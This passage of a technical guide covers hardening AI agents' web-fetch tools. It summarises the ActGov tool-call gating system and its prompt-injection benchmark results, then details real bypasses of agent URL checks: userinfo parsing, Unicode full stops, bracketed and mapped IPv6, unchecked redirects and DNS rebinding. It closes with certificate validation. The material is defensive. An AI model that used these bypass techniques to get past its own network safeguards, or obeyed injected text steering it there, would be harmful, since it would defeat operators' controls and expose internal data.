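*ActGov* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that does this for all of an agent's tool calls. It intercepts each call and describes it in a fixed set of records, such as whether the call sends data outward and where each argument came from. Software then applies rules to the records and allows or blocks the call. A language model fills in some of the records but doesn't make the decision. GPT-5.5 proposed the rules, a solver (a program that searches for logical gaps) tested them, and people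 reviewed them.

One rule accepts a download link if it matches a trusted host and is not next to injected text. A related record checks whether the host appeared in the user's request or in an earlier result that the system trusts. Checking only the host is weaker than checking the exact address, because it does not detect private data in the path or query. Other rules block outgoing actions that the task doesn't require and prevent credentials from being submitted to an untrusted address.

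Zhang and colleagues tested the system on two sets of simulated office, banking, shopping and similar tasks, AgentDojo and AgentDyn. They used half of the attacks to develop the rules and the other half to test them. The results for AgentDyn, which has the longer and less predictable tasks, were as follows:

| Model | Tasks completed without ActGov | Tasks completed with ActGov | Attacks that succeeded without ActGov | Attacks that succeeded with ActGov |
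|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-flash | 66.7% | 66.7% | 4.6% | 0.4% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 65.0% | 61.7% | 3.6% | 0.4% |
| DeepSeek-v4-pro | 76.7% | 60.0% | 8.6% | 0.7% |
| GPT-4o mini | 46.7% | 43.3% | 11.1% | 0.7% |

The task columns come from runs without an attack. On AgentDojo, no attacks succeeded with ActGov, compared with 3.1% to 6.9% without it. Task completion fell by 4 to 14 percentage points. Most attacks in both sets failed even against unprotected models, so the absolute gain is modest. The experiments tested all the rules together, so the download rule's contribution is unknown.

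ActGov still depends on a language model to judge where an argument came from. Hostile text might mislead the model at that step, but it can't change the rules.

The rules also transfer badly to new kinds of task. When Zhang and colleagues applied the rules from AgentDojo to AgentDyn, DeepSeek-v4-pro completed 10% of tasks, compared with 60% under the rules made for AgentDyn. In the other direction, completion fell from 75.5% to 22.4%. No attacks succeeded in either case, but this was because the system refused most of what the agent tried to do. A company whose agent does the same few jobs every day could develop rules from those jobs. A general browsing assistant would constantly get unfamiliar tasks, and rules of this kind would probably stop it from completing many of them.

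## When the address checked is not the address fetched

A list of approved sites or a rule on the exact address helps only if the agent's software contacts the machine the check approved. The software can reach a different machine for three reasons. The check and the client (the program that makes the request) may extract different hosts from the same URL. The server may redirect the client to an address nobody has checked. Or DNS may return one IP address during the check and another when the client connects.

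Researchers found all three problems in agent software in 2025 and 2026. Most of the cases have a CVE number, which identifies a flaw in a public catalogue, and many have a severity score from 0 to 10. The usual result was server-side request forgery (SSRF).

Several of the cases concern servers for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting language models to tools. Each server is a program that offers one or more tools, such as a web page fetcher. *Security Considerations for Model Context Protocol (MCP) Implementations in AI Agent Systems* (Syed, 2026) points out that the MCP specification has no binding security requirements, so each server's developer decides what to check. The document is an Internet-Draft, a proposal that anyone can submit to the IETF, and is not a standard.

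### Internal addresses

Software that fetches public pages for an agent should refuse to connect to the following IP addresses unless the developer has a reason to permit them:

| Kind | Ranges | What is there |
|---|---|---|
| Loopback | `127.0.0.0/8`, `::1` | Services on the machine itself |
| Private | `10.0.0.0/8`, `172.16.0.0/12`, `192.168.0.0/16`, `fc00::/7` | Other machines on a home, office or company network |
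| Link-local | `169.254.0.0/16`, `fe80::/10` | Machines on the same network segment, and cloud-metadata services |
| Carrier-grade NAT | `100.64.0.0/10` | Machines inside an internet provider's network |

The number after the slash is how many leading bits all addresses in the range share, so `10.0.0.0/8` covers every address whose first number is 10. The addresses with colons are IPv6 addresses, which use the newer version of the internet protocol.

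Cloud-metadata services are an especially attractive target. A virtual machine in a large cloud can contact 169.254.169.254 to get information about itself, which may include temporary credentials for the customer's account. GitLab's *GHSA-hv85-774v-26fg* (2026) reports that auth-fetch-mcp, an MCP server that fetches pages behind a login, did not validate URLs at all before May 2026. If it ran on a cloud machine, a request for the metadata address would return the credentials in the tool's response, and a companion tool could save them to disk.

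A check on the host name alone can't keep an agent away from internal addresses, because the owner of any domain can point it at one. An open-source plugin for LM Studio, a program for running language models on one's own computer, lets a model fetch web pages from that computer. According to the comments in *urlGuard.ts*, the plugin first refuses internal IP addresses and obvious internal names, such as `localhost` and anything ending in `.internal`. It then looks up the remaining names and checks the IP addresses that the DNS returns.

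Many developers added such checks only after someone reported a flaw, and the new checks often had flaws too. *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions* (2026) discusses Markdownify, an MCP server that converts web pages to Markdown, a simple text format. An attacker could get the model to request pages local to the server (CVE-2025-5276). A user later commented that the validation code was minimal and that every known bypass for the project it came from still worked.

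### Two programs, two readings of a URL

Browser Use, the open-source agent whose domain check Mudryi and colleagues bypassed, has an option for developers to list allowed domains. In version 0.1.44 the check worked in three steps:

1. A standard parser extracted the part of the URL between the two slashes and the path. This part contains the host, and it may also contain user information and a port.
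2. Browser Use's own code cut the result at the first colon to remove the port, and kept whatever came before the colon.
3. The code accepted the URL if that text matched an allowed domain or one of its subdomains.

This works for `docs.example.com:8443`. But a URL can also have a login name and password before the host, separated by a colon. The code then treated the login name as the host. An attacker could therefore use an approved domain as the login name and put any other host after the @ sign. The browser parsed the URL correctly and went to the other host. Mudryi and colleagues used this to reach a service on the agent's own machine.

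The check refused any URL that caused a parsing error, but this did not help here because cutting the URL in the wrong place produced the wrong host without an error.

Browser Use's developers fixed the flaw, CVE-2025-47241, in version 0.1.45. Mudryi and colleagues rated it critical because it disabled the package's only built-in restriction on domains. The GitHub-reviewed advisory also rates it critical, with a score of 9.3, according to *GHSA-x39x-9qw5-ghrf* (2025) in OSV's database of open-source software flaws. But Spain's national cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, gives it a medium score of 4.0 in *CVE-2025-47241* (2025). GitHub's score is based on the assumption of a serious loss of confidential data. The damage to a given user would have depended on what the agent's machine could reach.

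Developers can avoid this mistake by reading the host from the parser's host field, which Python's parser already had. They can also refuse every URL that contains user information, since few public pages need it.

ConnectOnion makes software for agents, and its *The check and the browser read different names* describes a less obvious mismatch in its remote browser. A module decides whether the browser may open a URL that a stranger has submitted. The module had 275 lines of tests, including 81 addresses that it had to refuse, and it recognised several unusual spellings of 127.0.0.1, such as a single large decimal number.

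A reviewer then added an ideographic full stop (。), which ends sentences in Chinese, to the end of a forbidden host name. The module allowed the address, and the browser would have opened Google Cloud's metadata service.

The cause was a conversion defined by the Unicode standard UTS #46. People type host names in many scripts and on many keyboards, so browsers convert each name to a uniform spelling before using it. The conversion changes capitals to lowercase, full-width digits to ordinary digits and the ideographic full stop to an ordinary dot. It also encodes names with non-ASCII letters in Punycode.

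ConnectOnion's module also ran this conversion, but only as its seventh step. An earlier step removed any final dot from the host name, since a final dot doesn't normally change which machine the name refers to. At that point the name still ended in the Chinese full stop, so the step removed nothing. The conversion then turned the Chinese full stop into an ordinary dot, so the name did not match the entry on the list of forbidden names.

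IP addresses had the same problem. When 127.0.0.1 was written with Chinese full stops, the module treated it as a hostname and left the decision to a later DNS lookup. The browser would have connected to the IP address without a lookup.

ConnectOnion fixed both problems by moving seven lines of code so that the conversion runs before every other check on the host. The tests had missed both problems because almost all their host names were plain ASCII. Even tests that run every line of a program can omit a whole class of input. The module compared names with a blocklist, whereas an allowlist would probably have refused the name with the Chinese full stop because it matched no entry.

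IPv6 addresses cause similar disagreements because they can be written in several ways. URLs enclose them in square brackets, which software has to remove before it can recognise the address. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-80347* (2026) describes an MCP server, mcp-fetch, whose check did not remove the brackets. The check therefore did not recognise the IP address and skipped the tests for internal ranges. It then looked up the bracketed text as a hostname, found no IP address and reported the URL as safe. The client removed the brackets and connected to the address.

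According to VulnCheck's *mcp-fetch through 1.6.3 server-side request forgery via unstripped IPv6 literal brackets*, an attacker who can influence the model's requests can get internal responses back into the conversation. The brackets would not have caused this if the check had failed closed by refusing the URL when the lookup returned nothing. The validator in Docs.rs' *agent-sdk 0.9.1*, a library for building agents in Rust, does refuse the URL in that case.

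An IPv6 address can also contain an IPv4 address, in the IPv4-mapped form. After the flaw of May 2026, auth-fetch-mcp had a check for internal addresses, but OSV's *CVE-2026-49857* (2026) explains that version 3.0.1 did not recognise a mapped loopback address written in hexadecimal. Parsers that follow the WHATWG standard write mapped addresses this way. This second flaw has a score of 7.4. SecureLayer7's *CVE-2026-49857* reports that version 3.0.2 decodes the hexadecimal part before testing it.

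ConnectOnion's reviewer found another error with mapped addresses. Operators of the remote browser could supply their own list of forbidden ranges, but in some cases the code could read the list only once. After checking the outer IPv6 address, it had no ranges left to compare with the IPv4 address inside. Software avoids most problems with different spellings of an address if it converts every IP address to its numeric value, extracts any IPv4 address inside it, and only then compares it with the forbidden ranges.

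In all these cases, the software should normalise the URL first, parse it once, and give the parsed result to both the check and the client. If the client receives the original text instead, it will parse it again and may find a different host. The parser should be the one the client uses. For an agent that drives a browser, this means a parser that follows WHATWG's standard, which differs in places from the older IETF syntax that many programming libraries use.

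Some software doesn't parse the URL before comparing it. LangChain, a widely used framework for building applications on language models, includes a crawler called `RecursiveUrlLoader`. By default, the crawler is meant to stay on the site where it starts. According to OSV's *CVE-2026-26019* (2026), it only checked whether each new URL began with the starting URL, so it could follow a link to a different domain whose name started the same way. It also didn't check for internal IP addresses. LangChain's developers fixed both problems in version 1.1.14 of the package.

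### Redirects after the check

Two weeks later, another flaw in the same crawler became public. The corrected version checked the first URL properly but then followed redirects automatically, without checking where they led. A public page could redirect the crawler to an internal address or a metadata service, according to NVD's *CVE-2026-27795*, an entry in the US government's vulnerability database. Version 1.1.18 turns automatic redirects off, and the crawler now follows each redirect only if its destination passes a check.

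The mistake is easy to make because common HTTP libraries follow redirects by default. The MCP server fetch-mcp had the same flaw. Miggo's *CVE-2025-65513* explains that its code checked whether the user's URL led to a private IP address, but did not check the destinations of any redirects. The flaw affected version 1.0.2 and earlier, and OSV's *GHSA-8fxj-2g9q-8fjw* (2025) gives it a medium severity score of 6.3.

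In April 2026 the same flaw appeared in another part of LangChain, a tool that downloads a page and splits it at its headings. According to OSV's *CVE-2026-41481* (2026), this tool also checked the first URL and then let a standard library follow redirects. The crawler is in LangChain's JavaScript code and the splitter is in its Python code, so fixing one did not fix the other. A project with several tools that fetch pages would do better to use one shared fetching function per language, so that each fix applies to every tool in that language.

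Developers have three main ways to handle redirects:

| Policy | What it prevents | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse all redirects | The client never goes to a second address | Short links and moved pages fail, as does the common step from `example.com` to `www.example.com` |
| Check each destination | The client goes only to addresses that would have passed as a first request | The code is more complicated and needs a limit on the number of steps |
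| Stay on the same host | The client cannot move to another site | Many harmless redirects fail, and the client still has to check the IP address again |

Refusing all redirects is the safest policy and the easiest to program. Syed recommends it as the default for MCP servers, and says that a server that follows redirects must validate the IP address of each destination as it did for the first. LangChain's developers kept redirects in the crawler, which would miss many pages without them, but turned them off in a function that downloads images only to measure their size.

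Allowing redirects only within the same host is a compromise for sites that often move pages. The software should compare the scheme and port as well as the host. Otherwise, a redirect could lead from an encrypted connection to an unencrypted one, or to another service on the same machine. The rule also blocks redirects between `example.com` and `www.example.com`, because they are different hosts. Developers could allow redirects within one registrable domain, but this would be a mistake on shared hosting.

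Software should check each redirect destination against every rule it applied to the first URL, including the allowlist. *Safe Fetch MCP Server*, according to its description, does this simply by running each redirect from the beginning through the same code as the original request, which avoids a separate and possibly weaker check for redirects.

Following some redirects means repeating a POST request, including its data, at the new address. If the host has changed, the client should drop any credentials meant for the old host and check again whether the developer's rules allow it to send the data.

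Browsers need more than this, because a page can open another address with a script or an HTML tag, without an HTTP redirect. The advisory for auth-fetch-mcp recommends a check inside Playwright, Microsoft's library for controlling a browser, that would run each time the browser goes to a new page. An automation library may call the check only for the first address in a redirect, so developers should test that it also runs for the later ones. A check that runs only on new pages also misses the images and scripts that a page loads.

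A missed redirect can do more damage in a browser than in a simple fetch tool. Syed cites a public report of SSRF in Microsoft's MCP server for Playwright. Such a server may use a person's browser profile, so an attacker could reach not only internal services but also pages where that person is already logged in.

### DNS rebinding

Even if both programs agree on the host and the server sends no redirect, the host's IP address can change between the check and the request. The owner of a domain controls the answers that the DNS gives for it. In a DNS rebinding attack, the owner changes the answer at the right moment:

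1. Injected text leads the agent to request a page on the attacker's domain.
2. The check looks up the domain. The attacker's DNS server returns a public IP address, so the URL passes.
3. The client looks up the domain again to make its connection. The attacker's DNS server now returns 127.0.0.1 or the address of a metadata service.
4. The client connects to the internal service, and the tool passes the response to the model.

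Each DNS answer includes a time to live, the number of seconds other machines may reuse the answer. An attacker can set the time to live to zero so that every lookup produces a new query.

LM Studio's developers acknowledge this gap in the comments in their guard's code. The plugin looks up each host name before it fetches a page and again for each redirect, but the client then makes its own lookup. The developers write that the present defence stops simple attacks and "is NOT a hardened sandbox". They say the complete fix is to make the client connect to the IP address that the check approved, and they have left it for a later version.

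The validator in agent-sdk has a similar limit. It looks up the host, refuses it if any resulting IP address is internal, and otherwise returns the URL without the IP addresses it checked, so the client has to look up the host again.

A check in advance can't close this gap if the client looks up the hostname again afterwards. The attacker's server can answer each query differently, so a second check or a shorter delay only makes the attack harder to time. Checking after the response arrives is too late, because the request may already have changed something on the internal service.

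LangChain arrived at the remedy in stages. Its image function downloads images from a URL to estimate how many tokens they will use. The developers first added a check for internal addresses, a 50 MB limit and a five-second timeout, according to Corgea's *LangChain affected by SSRF via image_url token counting in ChatOpenAI.get_num_tokens_from_messages*, which covers CVE-2026-26013. But NVD's *CVE-2026-41488* (2026) records that the check and the download made separate DNS lookups, which allowed rebinding.

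GitLab's *CVE-2026-41488* (2026) gives the flaw a low score of 3.1 because the function used the downloaded file only to find the image's dimensions and never returned its contents. An attacker could at most infer from errors or delays whether an internal service existed. In a tool that returns pages to a model, the same mistake could expose the full response.

Version 1.1.14 of the `langchain-openai` package fixes the problem with a technique called pinning. According to GCVE's *GHSA-r7w7-9xr2-qq2r* (2026), the new code looks up the host, checks every IP address in the answer, and connects to a checked address without looking up the host again. It also doesn't follow redirects. The code has to check every address because a client may try the next one if the first doesn't respond.

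A pinned client still needs the host name. Many websites can share one IP address, so the client includes the name in its request to get the right site. It also compares the name with the server's certificate. This check partly protects against rebinding even without pinning, since an internal service is unlikely to have a valid certificate for the attacker's domain. It doesn't protect requests over plain HTTP, which metadata services typically use.

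An egress proxy can provide the same protection for several tools at once. The tool sends the host name to the proxy, which looks it up, checks the IP addresses and makes the connection. Developers who rely on a proxy should confirm that it checks the addresses, because a proxy that only compares names with an allowlist will connect to an internal address if DNS returns one. A tool behind a proxy usually can't pin the IP address itself, because the proxy connects using its own lookup.

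A firewall on the machine or container can also block connections to internal ranges. It acts on the IP address of the connection, so rebinding and unusual URL spellings don't affect it. Syed recommends such limits as well as the check at connection time, so that a bug in the tool doesn't expose the internal network. Corgea's advisory suggests them for users who can't install LangChain's fix immediately. But a firewall that works only with IP addresses is a poor way to enforce a list of approved sites, because many sites share addresses with others or change them often.

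Rebinding is mainly a danger for agents that can visit a wide range of sites. If the software permits only a few hosts, the attacker has to control the DNS answers for one of them, for instance by taking over an expired domain. Public reports suggest that agents with wide access often lack protection. Syed cites three such reports about a fetch server in the MCP project's own repository. The server passed URLs to an HTTP client without checking the IP address.

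Security advisories also use the term "DNS rebinding" for an attack in the opposite direction, in which a malicious website gets a visitor's browser to send requests to an MCP server on the visitor's own computer. Mondoo's *GHSA-9h52-p55h-vw2f* describes this flaw in the official Python toolkit for MCP, which left protection off by default for servers that communicate over HTTP. *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to MCP systems, lists both attacks under one heading and recommends pinning, which protects an agent that fetches pages. A local server needs a different defence, such as refusing requests whose headers name an unfamiliar host, so turning on a toolkit's "DNS rebinding protection" may not protect the agent's own requests.

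DNS lookups can also carry data out when software refuses all other connections. Infosecurity Magazine's *Security Flaw in AWS Bedrock Code Interpreter Raises Alarms* reports that researchers demonstrated this in March 2026 in the sandbox of AWS Bedrock AgentCore Code Interpreter, and that Amazon considers the lookups intended behaviour. A fetch tool should therefore check a host against its allowlist before looking up the host's address.

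### A procedure for each fetch

The following pseudocode puts these defences in order for a tool that makes its own connections. "Refuse" means the procedure stops and returns an error.

```
function safe_fetch(url_text, method, data, credentials):
    url = normalise_and_parse(url_text)      # the client's own parser
    previous_host = none

    repeat at most 4 times:                  # first request + 3 redirects
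        refuse if url could not be parsed
        refuse if url.scheme is not "https"
        refuse if url contains user information
        refuse if url.port is not permitted
        refuse if the allowlist or address rules reject
               url, method or data

        if previous_host exists and url.host differs from it:
            credentials = none

        ips = look_up(url.host)              # the only lookup for this step
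        refuse if the lookup failed or ips is empty
        refuse if any address in ips is internal

        connection = connect_to(ips, url.port)     # no second lookup
        refuse if the certificate is not valid for url.host

        response = send(connection, url, method, data, credentials,
                        follow_redirects = false,
                        size_limit, time_limit)

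        if response is not a redirect:
            return response

        previous_host = url.host
        method, data = apply_redirect_rules(response, method, data)
        url = normalise_and_parse(response.location, relative_to = url)

    refuse                                   # too many redirects
```

Every check and the client use the same parsed `url`, so no later step can extract a different host from the original text. If the URL contains an IP address instead of a name, `look_up` returns that address without contacting the DNS, and the test for internal addresses still applies. A redirect may give only a new path, so the parser needs the previous URL to work out the full destination.

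By default, agent-sdk follows at most three redirects. Developers can change this limit or set it to zero to refuse redirects. Some will also need to allow plain HTTP for older sites, which leaves no certificate to check and makes the pinned connection more important.

When the tool uses an egress proxy, the proxy should look up the host, test for internal addresses and make the connection. The tool can do the other steps but should not look up the host itself, because its result may differ from the proxy's and the lookup could leak data in the host name.

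Developers can start testing with Syed's open-source scanner, mcp-safeguard. It sends an MCP server an ordinary URL, a URL that redirects to a restricted address, and the address of a metadata service, and reports a flaw if the server reaches a restricted destination. So far he has tested the scanner only on servers built for the purpose. The three requests don't test for DNS rebinding, so developers need to add a test domain whose DNS answer changes between lookups. They should also try host names with non-ASCII characters, bracketed and mapped IPv6 addresses, and a lookup that fails.

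## Certificate checks

After a fetch tool connects to a permitted IP address, it still needs to validate the server's certificate to confirm that the right server answered. Validation protects the agent from anyone who intercepts or diverts its connection, but it does little against a dishonest site owner, who can get a valid certificate for free.

The client validates the certificate before it sends the path, the query or any credentials, so if validation fails, it doesn't send any private data they contain. It has usually already sent the host name, in the DNS lookup and in its first message to the server.

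### The steps of validation

A certificate contains one or more host names, a public key, a start date and an expiry date. It also carries the signature of a certificate authority (CA), the organisation that issued it. Browsers and operating systems keep a store of root certificates from the CAs they trust. A root usually signs an intermediate certificate, which in turn signs the certificates of individual sites. Full validation has six steps:

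1. **Chain.** The client looks for a chain from the site's certificate to a root in its store. If it finds none, someone on the network may have made their own certificate to intercept the connection.
2. **Signatures.** The client verifies each signature with the public key of the certificate above it. A failure may reveal a forged certificate, or one that somebody altered to add a host name.
3. **Host name.** The client compares the host in the URL with the names in the certificate. A mismatch may mean that a false DNS answer led the client to another server, whose owner has a valid certificate for a different name.
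4. **Dates.** The client compares the current time with the start and expiry dates. An expired certificate may mean that an attacker is using an old key, perhaps one stolen from a previous server.
5. **Revocation.** The client finds out whether the CA has cancelled the certificate early. CAs do this after someone steals a key, for example, or when they discover that they issued a certificate to the wrong person.
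6. **Certificate Transparency (CT).** The client looks for signed proof that the certificate was submitted to public logs. If there is none, a CA may have issued the certificate secretly, either by mistake or after a break-in.

The server must also prove during the connection that it holds the private key matching the certificate. Otherwise anyone could copy a bank's certificate, which is public, and present it as their own.

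Many certificate checks fail for innocent reasons. For example, an administrator may have forgotten to renew a certificate or to install the intermediate certificate. The client can't distinguish these cases from an attack, so it should refuse the connection.

Browsers carry out all six steps to some extent, but many simpler HTTP libraries, including Python's standard one, skip the revocation and CT checks by default. *TLS Certificate and Domain Feature Analysis of Phishing Domains* (Pelekoudas, Bolis and colleagues, 2026) explains that CT logs are public and append-only. Domain owners can watch them for certificates they never requested. The logs also accept certificates for phishing sites, so an entry is no evidence that a site is legitimate.

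Checking for revocation is the least reliable step. The client can download a list of revoked certificates (a CRL) or ask a server about one certificate (OCSP). The CA/Browser Forum, a voluntary group of certificate authorities (CAs) and browser makers that sets the rules for public certificates, said in *Ballot SC081v3* (2025) that neither method protects users adequately. Queries slow down pages and often time out, and CAs don't always revoke certificates on time, although the rules require them to do so within 24 hours in some circumstances. Many clients accept the certificate if no answer arrives, so an attacker who controls the network can block the query. A client that rejects the certificate instead will fail on legitimate sites whenever the revocation service is down.

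### What a valid certificate proves

Passing a certificate check proves that the connection is encrypted to someone who holds the certificate's private key. It also shows that the person who requested the certificate controlled the host name when the certificate authority checked, but it doesn't identify that person.

Most sites use domain-validated certificates, for which the certificate authority (CA) checks only that the applicant controls the domain name. Free services such as Let's Encrypt have automated the process. The site's software requests a certificate, and the CA replies with a random value. The software puts this value at a set address on the site or in the domain's DNS records. If the CA finds the value there, it issues the certificate. This usually takes less than a minute and involves no human judgement.

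The owner of `example-login.example` can get a certificate for that name even if the site imitates the login page of `example.com`. The certificate's chain, signatures, name and dates are all correct, and no step in the procedure compares the page with the site it imitates.

Certificate authorities check an applicant's identity more strictly for organisation-validated and extended-validation certificates than for domain-validated ones. Standard certificate validation treats all three kinds alike, so an agent's developer would need a separate rule to require a stricter kind, and that rule would block most legitimate sites.

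The CA's evidence can also be out of date. Under the rules in force before March 2026, a CA could reuse its check of a domain for 398 days and then issue a certificate that lasted another 398, so a valid certificate could rest on a check made up to 796 days earlier. The CA/Browser Forum notes that a domain can expire and change hands while a certificate for it remains valid. The former owner then still has a working key, but must also divert the connection to use it.

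Someone who buys a lapsed domain can get a new certificate for it immediately. The researchers who bought Salesforce's lapsed domain in the ForcedLeak case could have done so, and certificate validation would not have stopped the data from reaching them.

### Phishing sites that use HTTPS

The most recent figure comes from Zscaler, which filters its customers' web traffic. In June 2026, Help Net Security's *Cybercriminals are moving away from mass phishing campaigns* reported that more than 95% of the phishing activity Zscaler observed used encrypted connections. Zscaler sells inspection of encrypted traffic, so it has an interest in reporting a high number, but earlier counts from another source had been rising towards this level for years.

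The security company PhishLabs supplied those counts to the Anti-Phishing Working Group (APWG), an industry association. NetSec.news gives the figures for 2016 and 2017, and the 2017 figure is based on 54,631 phishing sites. Digital Transactions gives the figures for 2019 and 2020.

| Period | Share using HTTPS | What the share measures |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2016 | 3% | Phishing sites |
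| Third quarter of 2017 | Almost 25% | Phishing sites |
| Second quarter of 2019 | About 55% | Phishing sites |
| Second quarter of 2020 | 77.6% | Phishing sites |
| Zscaler's 2026 report | More than 95% | Phishing activity seen by Zscaler |

The last row isn't strictly comparable with the others, because a busy site can account for much more activity than a quiet one. The APWG doesn't seem to have published an equally recent count of sites. Its *Phishing Activity Trends Report, 2nd Quarter 2026* (2026) counts 1,069,681 phishing attacks between April and June but gives no HTTPS share.

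Trend Micro's *HTTPS Protocol Now Used in 58% of Phishing Websites* attributes the earlier rise partly to free certificates, which removed a cost that had deterred criminals. Criminals also break into legitimate sites and put their pages there. Such a page has the site's certificate and good history.

Developers still have good reason to refuse plain HTTP, because anyone on the network route can read or change an unencrypted page. But this check would have missed more than 95% of the phishing Zscaler saw.

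### Certificate details as risk signals

Some software also examines the details of a valid certificate, such as who issued it, how long it lasts, how many names it covers and when a certificate for the site's name first appeared in the CT logs. These details can make a site more or less suspicious, but a legitimate site can have any of them.

*PhiShark2026* (Çolhak, Demirkıran and colleagues, 2026) provides the best recent figures. It compares 33,387 scans of phishing pages, collected between April and August 2026, with 34,115 scans of apparently harmless pages, screened with Google's Web Risk service and the team's own tool. Among sites not on free hosting platforms, Let's Encrypt had issued the certificates in 68.0% of the phishing scans and 38.3% of the harmless ones.

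That difference is real but doesn't help much in judging a single site. If one site in 1,000 is a phishing site, learning that a site uses Let's Encrypt would raise the estimated chance that it is phishing to about 1.8 in 1,000. The signal may be weaker still on the wider web, where HTTP Archive, a project that surveys websites, found Let's Encrypt certificates on 52.6% of sites. A rule that refused those certificates would block about half of all websites.

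The validity period separated phishing certificates from harmless ones better. In the same data, 92.8% of phishing certificates were valid for 91 days or less, while 38.2% of harmless ones were valid for more than 180 days. At most 7.2% of phishing certificates could have been valid for that long, so these long certificates were at least five times as common on harmless sites. Çolhak and colleagues still treat certificates as "transport context rather than proof of ownership or legitimacy".

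The number of names on a certificate is harder to interpret. Researchers have associated long lists of names with phishing, because criminals reuse one certificate for many domains, but content delivery networks also put many unrelated customers on one certificate. A hosting company may use one wildcard certificate for all its customers' subdomains, so the certificate's details describe the company, not the customer. This matters because about 45% of the phishing scans in PhiShark2026 were of pages on free hosting.

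Pelekoudas and colleagues examined phishing domains under Denmark's .dk ending and found that no single certificate or domain feature was a reliable sign of phishing. Several features differed between phishing domains and very popular ones, but the phishing domains often resembled ordinary domains with few visitors. An agent that collects prices from small local businesses would visit many low-traffic domains, so strict rules on certificate details would probably make it refuse legitimate sites frequently.

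The study searched the stored records of Netlas, a search engine for internet infrastructure, and found certificates for only 35.4% of its phishing domains. Some of the others may still have used HTTPS, since Netlas also had no certificate for 11.9% of the popular domains.

### Shorter lifetimes

The age of a site's current certificate used to be a rough clue to how long the site's name had been in use. A certificate issued ten months ago, for example, showed at least ten months of use. New limits on certificate lifetimes are removing this clue.

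The first version of the CA/Browser Forum's rules allowed 60 months, with a later reduction to 39. The limit fell to 825 days in March 2018, according to the revision history in the CA/Browser Forum's *Latest Baseline Requirements*, and later to 398. In April 2025 the Forum voted to reduce it further. Of the CAs that voted, 25 were in favour and five abstained, and Apple, Google, Microsoft and Mozilla all voted in favour. Helme, in *Shorter certificates are coming*, sets out the schedule:

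| Date of issue | Maximum lifetime |
|---|---|
| Before 15 March 2026 | 398 days |
| From 15 March 2026 | 200 days |
| From 15 March 2027 | 100 days |
| From 15 March 2029 | 47 days |

The first reduction is already in force. Stanford University IT's *Certificates limited to 199-day expirations* confirms the March 2026 limit. The limits depend on the date of issue, so a certificate issued in early March 2026 can remain valid into April 2027.

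From 2029, newly issued public certificates will last at most 47 days, for banks and phishing sites alike. A rule that rejects certificates less than a month old would then block a large share of legitimate sites at any given time. The difference in certificate lifetimes that Çolhak and colleagues measured will disappear even sooner. The last 200-day certificates expire at the end of September 2027, and after that no valid public certificate will have a lifetime above 100 days. Software trained to use that difference on 2026 data will need retraining before then.

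The time since a name's first certificate is still a usable sign of its age, because Certificate Transparency logs keep old entries after renewals. But a new subdomain of an old site looks new, and a subdomain under a wildcard certificate may never appear in the logs by name. A criminal who buys a lapsed domain also inherits its certificate history. Registration dates have some of the same problems.

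Shorter lifetimes do improve validation itself. A thief can use a stolen key for at most 47 days if nobody revokes the certificate. CAs will also have to check domains more often, because they will be able to reuse a check for only 10 days, down from 398. A certificate will then expire at most 57 days after the domain check, instead of 796.

### How agents lose the check

All major browsers and most HTTP libraries validate certificates by default. Agents usually lose this check because a developer changes a setting or puts other software between the agent and the site.

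**Automation settings.** Browser automation libraries have an option to ignore HTTPS errors, such as `ignoreHTTPSErrors` in Playwright. Python's Requests library has an equivalent, `verify=False`. Developers use these options to test sites on their own machines, which often have self-signed certificates (signed by the site's operator instead of a CA). If the option stays on in the finished agent, anyone who can intercept its traffic can impersonate any site. Developers can avoid this by adding the test site's certificate to the test machine's trust store and leaving validation on everywhere.

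Programmers made similar mistakes before there were browser agents. Pradeep, Rao and colleagues (2022), in *Not Your Average App*, tested 424 Android browsers collected in 2021 and found that 10% did not validate certificates properly.

Some tools read a site's certificate on one connection and then make the real request on another. The second connection may reach a different server, for the same reasons that a second DNS lookup may return a different IP address. A server can also present different certificates to different visitors. Çolhak and colleagues used separate programs for the browser and the certificate, which suits a research dataset because nobody relies on the certificate check to protect a request. An agent's software should validate the certificate on the connection that will carry the request, and read any risk signals from that same certificate.

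**Company proxies.** Many companies decrypt and inspect their employees' web traffic through a proxy. The proxy is supposed to validate the site's certificate. It then gives the client a replacement signed by the company's own CA, which the client accepts because the company has installed its root certificate on the machine.

Zscaler's *ThreatLabz 2026 Phishing and Initial Access Report* (2026) argues that security teams can't see phishing sites or what follows a click unless they inspect encrypted traffic. It reports that 87% of the malicious activity the company blocked in 2025 arrived over encrypted connections.

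When the company's proxy replaces a site's certificate, the agent no longer sees the original. The replacement always lists the company as issuer, and the proxy chooses the dates and names. *CA/Browser Forum Certificate Validity Updates 2025* (PKI Solutions, 2025) notes that the Forum's rules cover only public certificates, so the replacement doesn't have to follow the new limits on lifetimes. Any check of revocation, CT or certificate details has to run in the proxy, because the agent can't tell if the proxy has accepted an expired or forged certificate.

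These proxies can also lead developers to turn validation off. Some programming languages and containers keep their own trust stores, which don't contain the company's root certificate, so every fetch fails. Adding the root to that store solves the problem, but disabling validation is quicker and appears to work just as well.

A browser's certificate warning often includes a way to continue to the site, and an agent that can click buttons can use it. Developers should therefore have their software stop loading the page after a certificate error and give the model only the error message.

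### Testing with badssl.com

Developers can test for all these problems with badssl.com, a public site with subdomains that are faulty on purpose. Useful tests include the following:

| Host | Fault |
|---|---|
| `expired.badssl.com` | The certificate has expired |
| `wrong.host.badssl.com` | The certificate doesn't cover this host name |
| `self-signed.badssl.com` | The operator, not a CA, signed the certificate |
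| `untrusted-root.badssl.com` | The chain leads to a root outside the trust store |
| `revoked.badssl.com` | The CA has revoked the certificate |

The agent should fetch each test page with the settings, container and proxy it will use in production, because a request from a developer's laptop may use a different trust store. Each of these fetches should fail. A fetch of an ordinary HTTPS site should succeed, which rules out a general network fault. If the agent has an allowlist, the developer needs to add the test hosts temporarily, or the allowlist will block them before the client receives a certificate.

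The reason for each failure matters too, because a client that never checks revocation will still refuse a revoked certificate once it expires. Behind an inspecting proxy, the tests mainly measure whether the proxy validates certificates. If the agent can read the page with the expired certificate, the proxy has probably replaced it with a valid one.

Companies that don't want to depend on a public test site can build their own. The browser tests in *Browser Security Posture Analysis* (Cohen, 2025) use `expired.badssl.com` by default but let an organisation substitute internal hosts.

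### Results for eight browser agents

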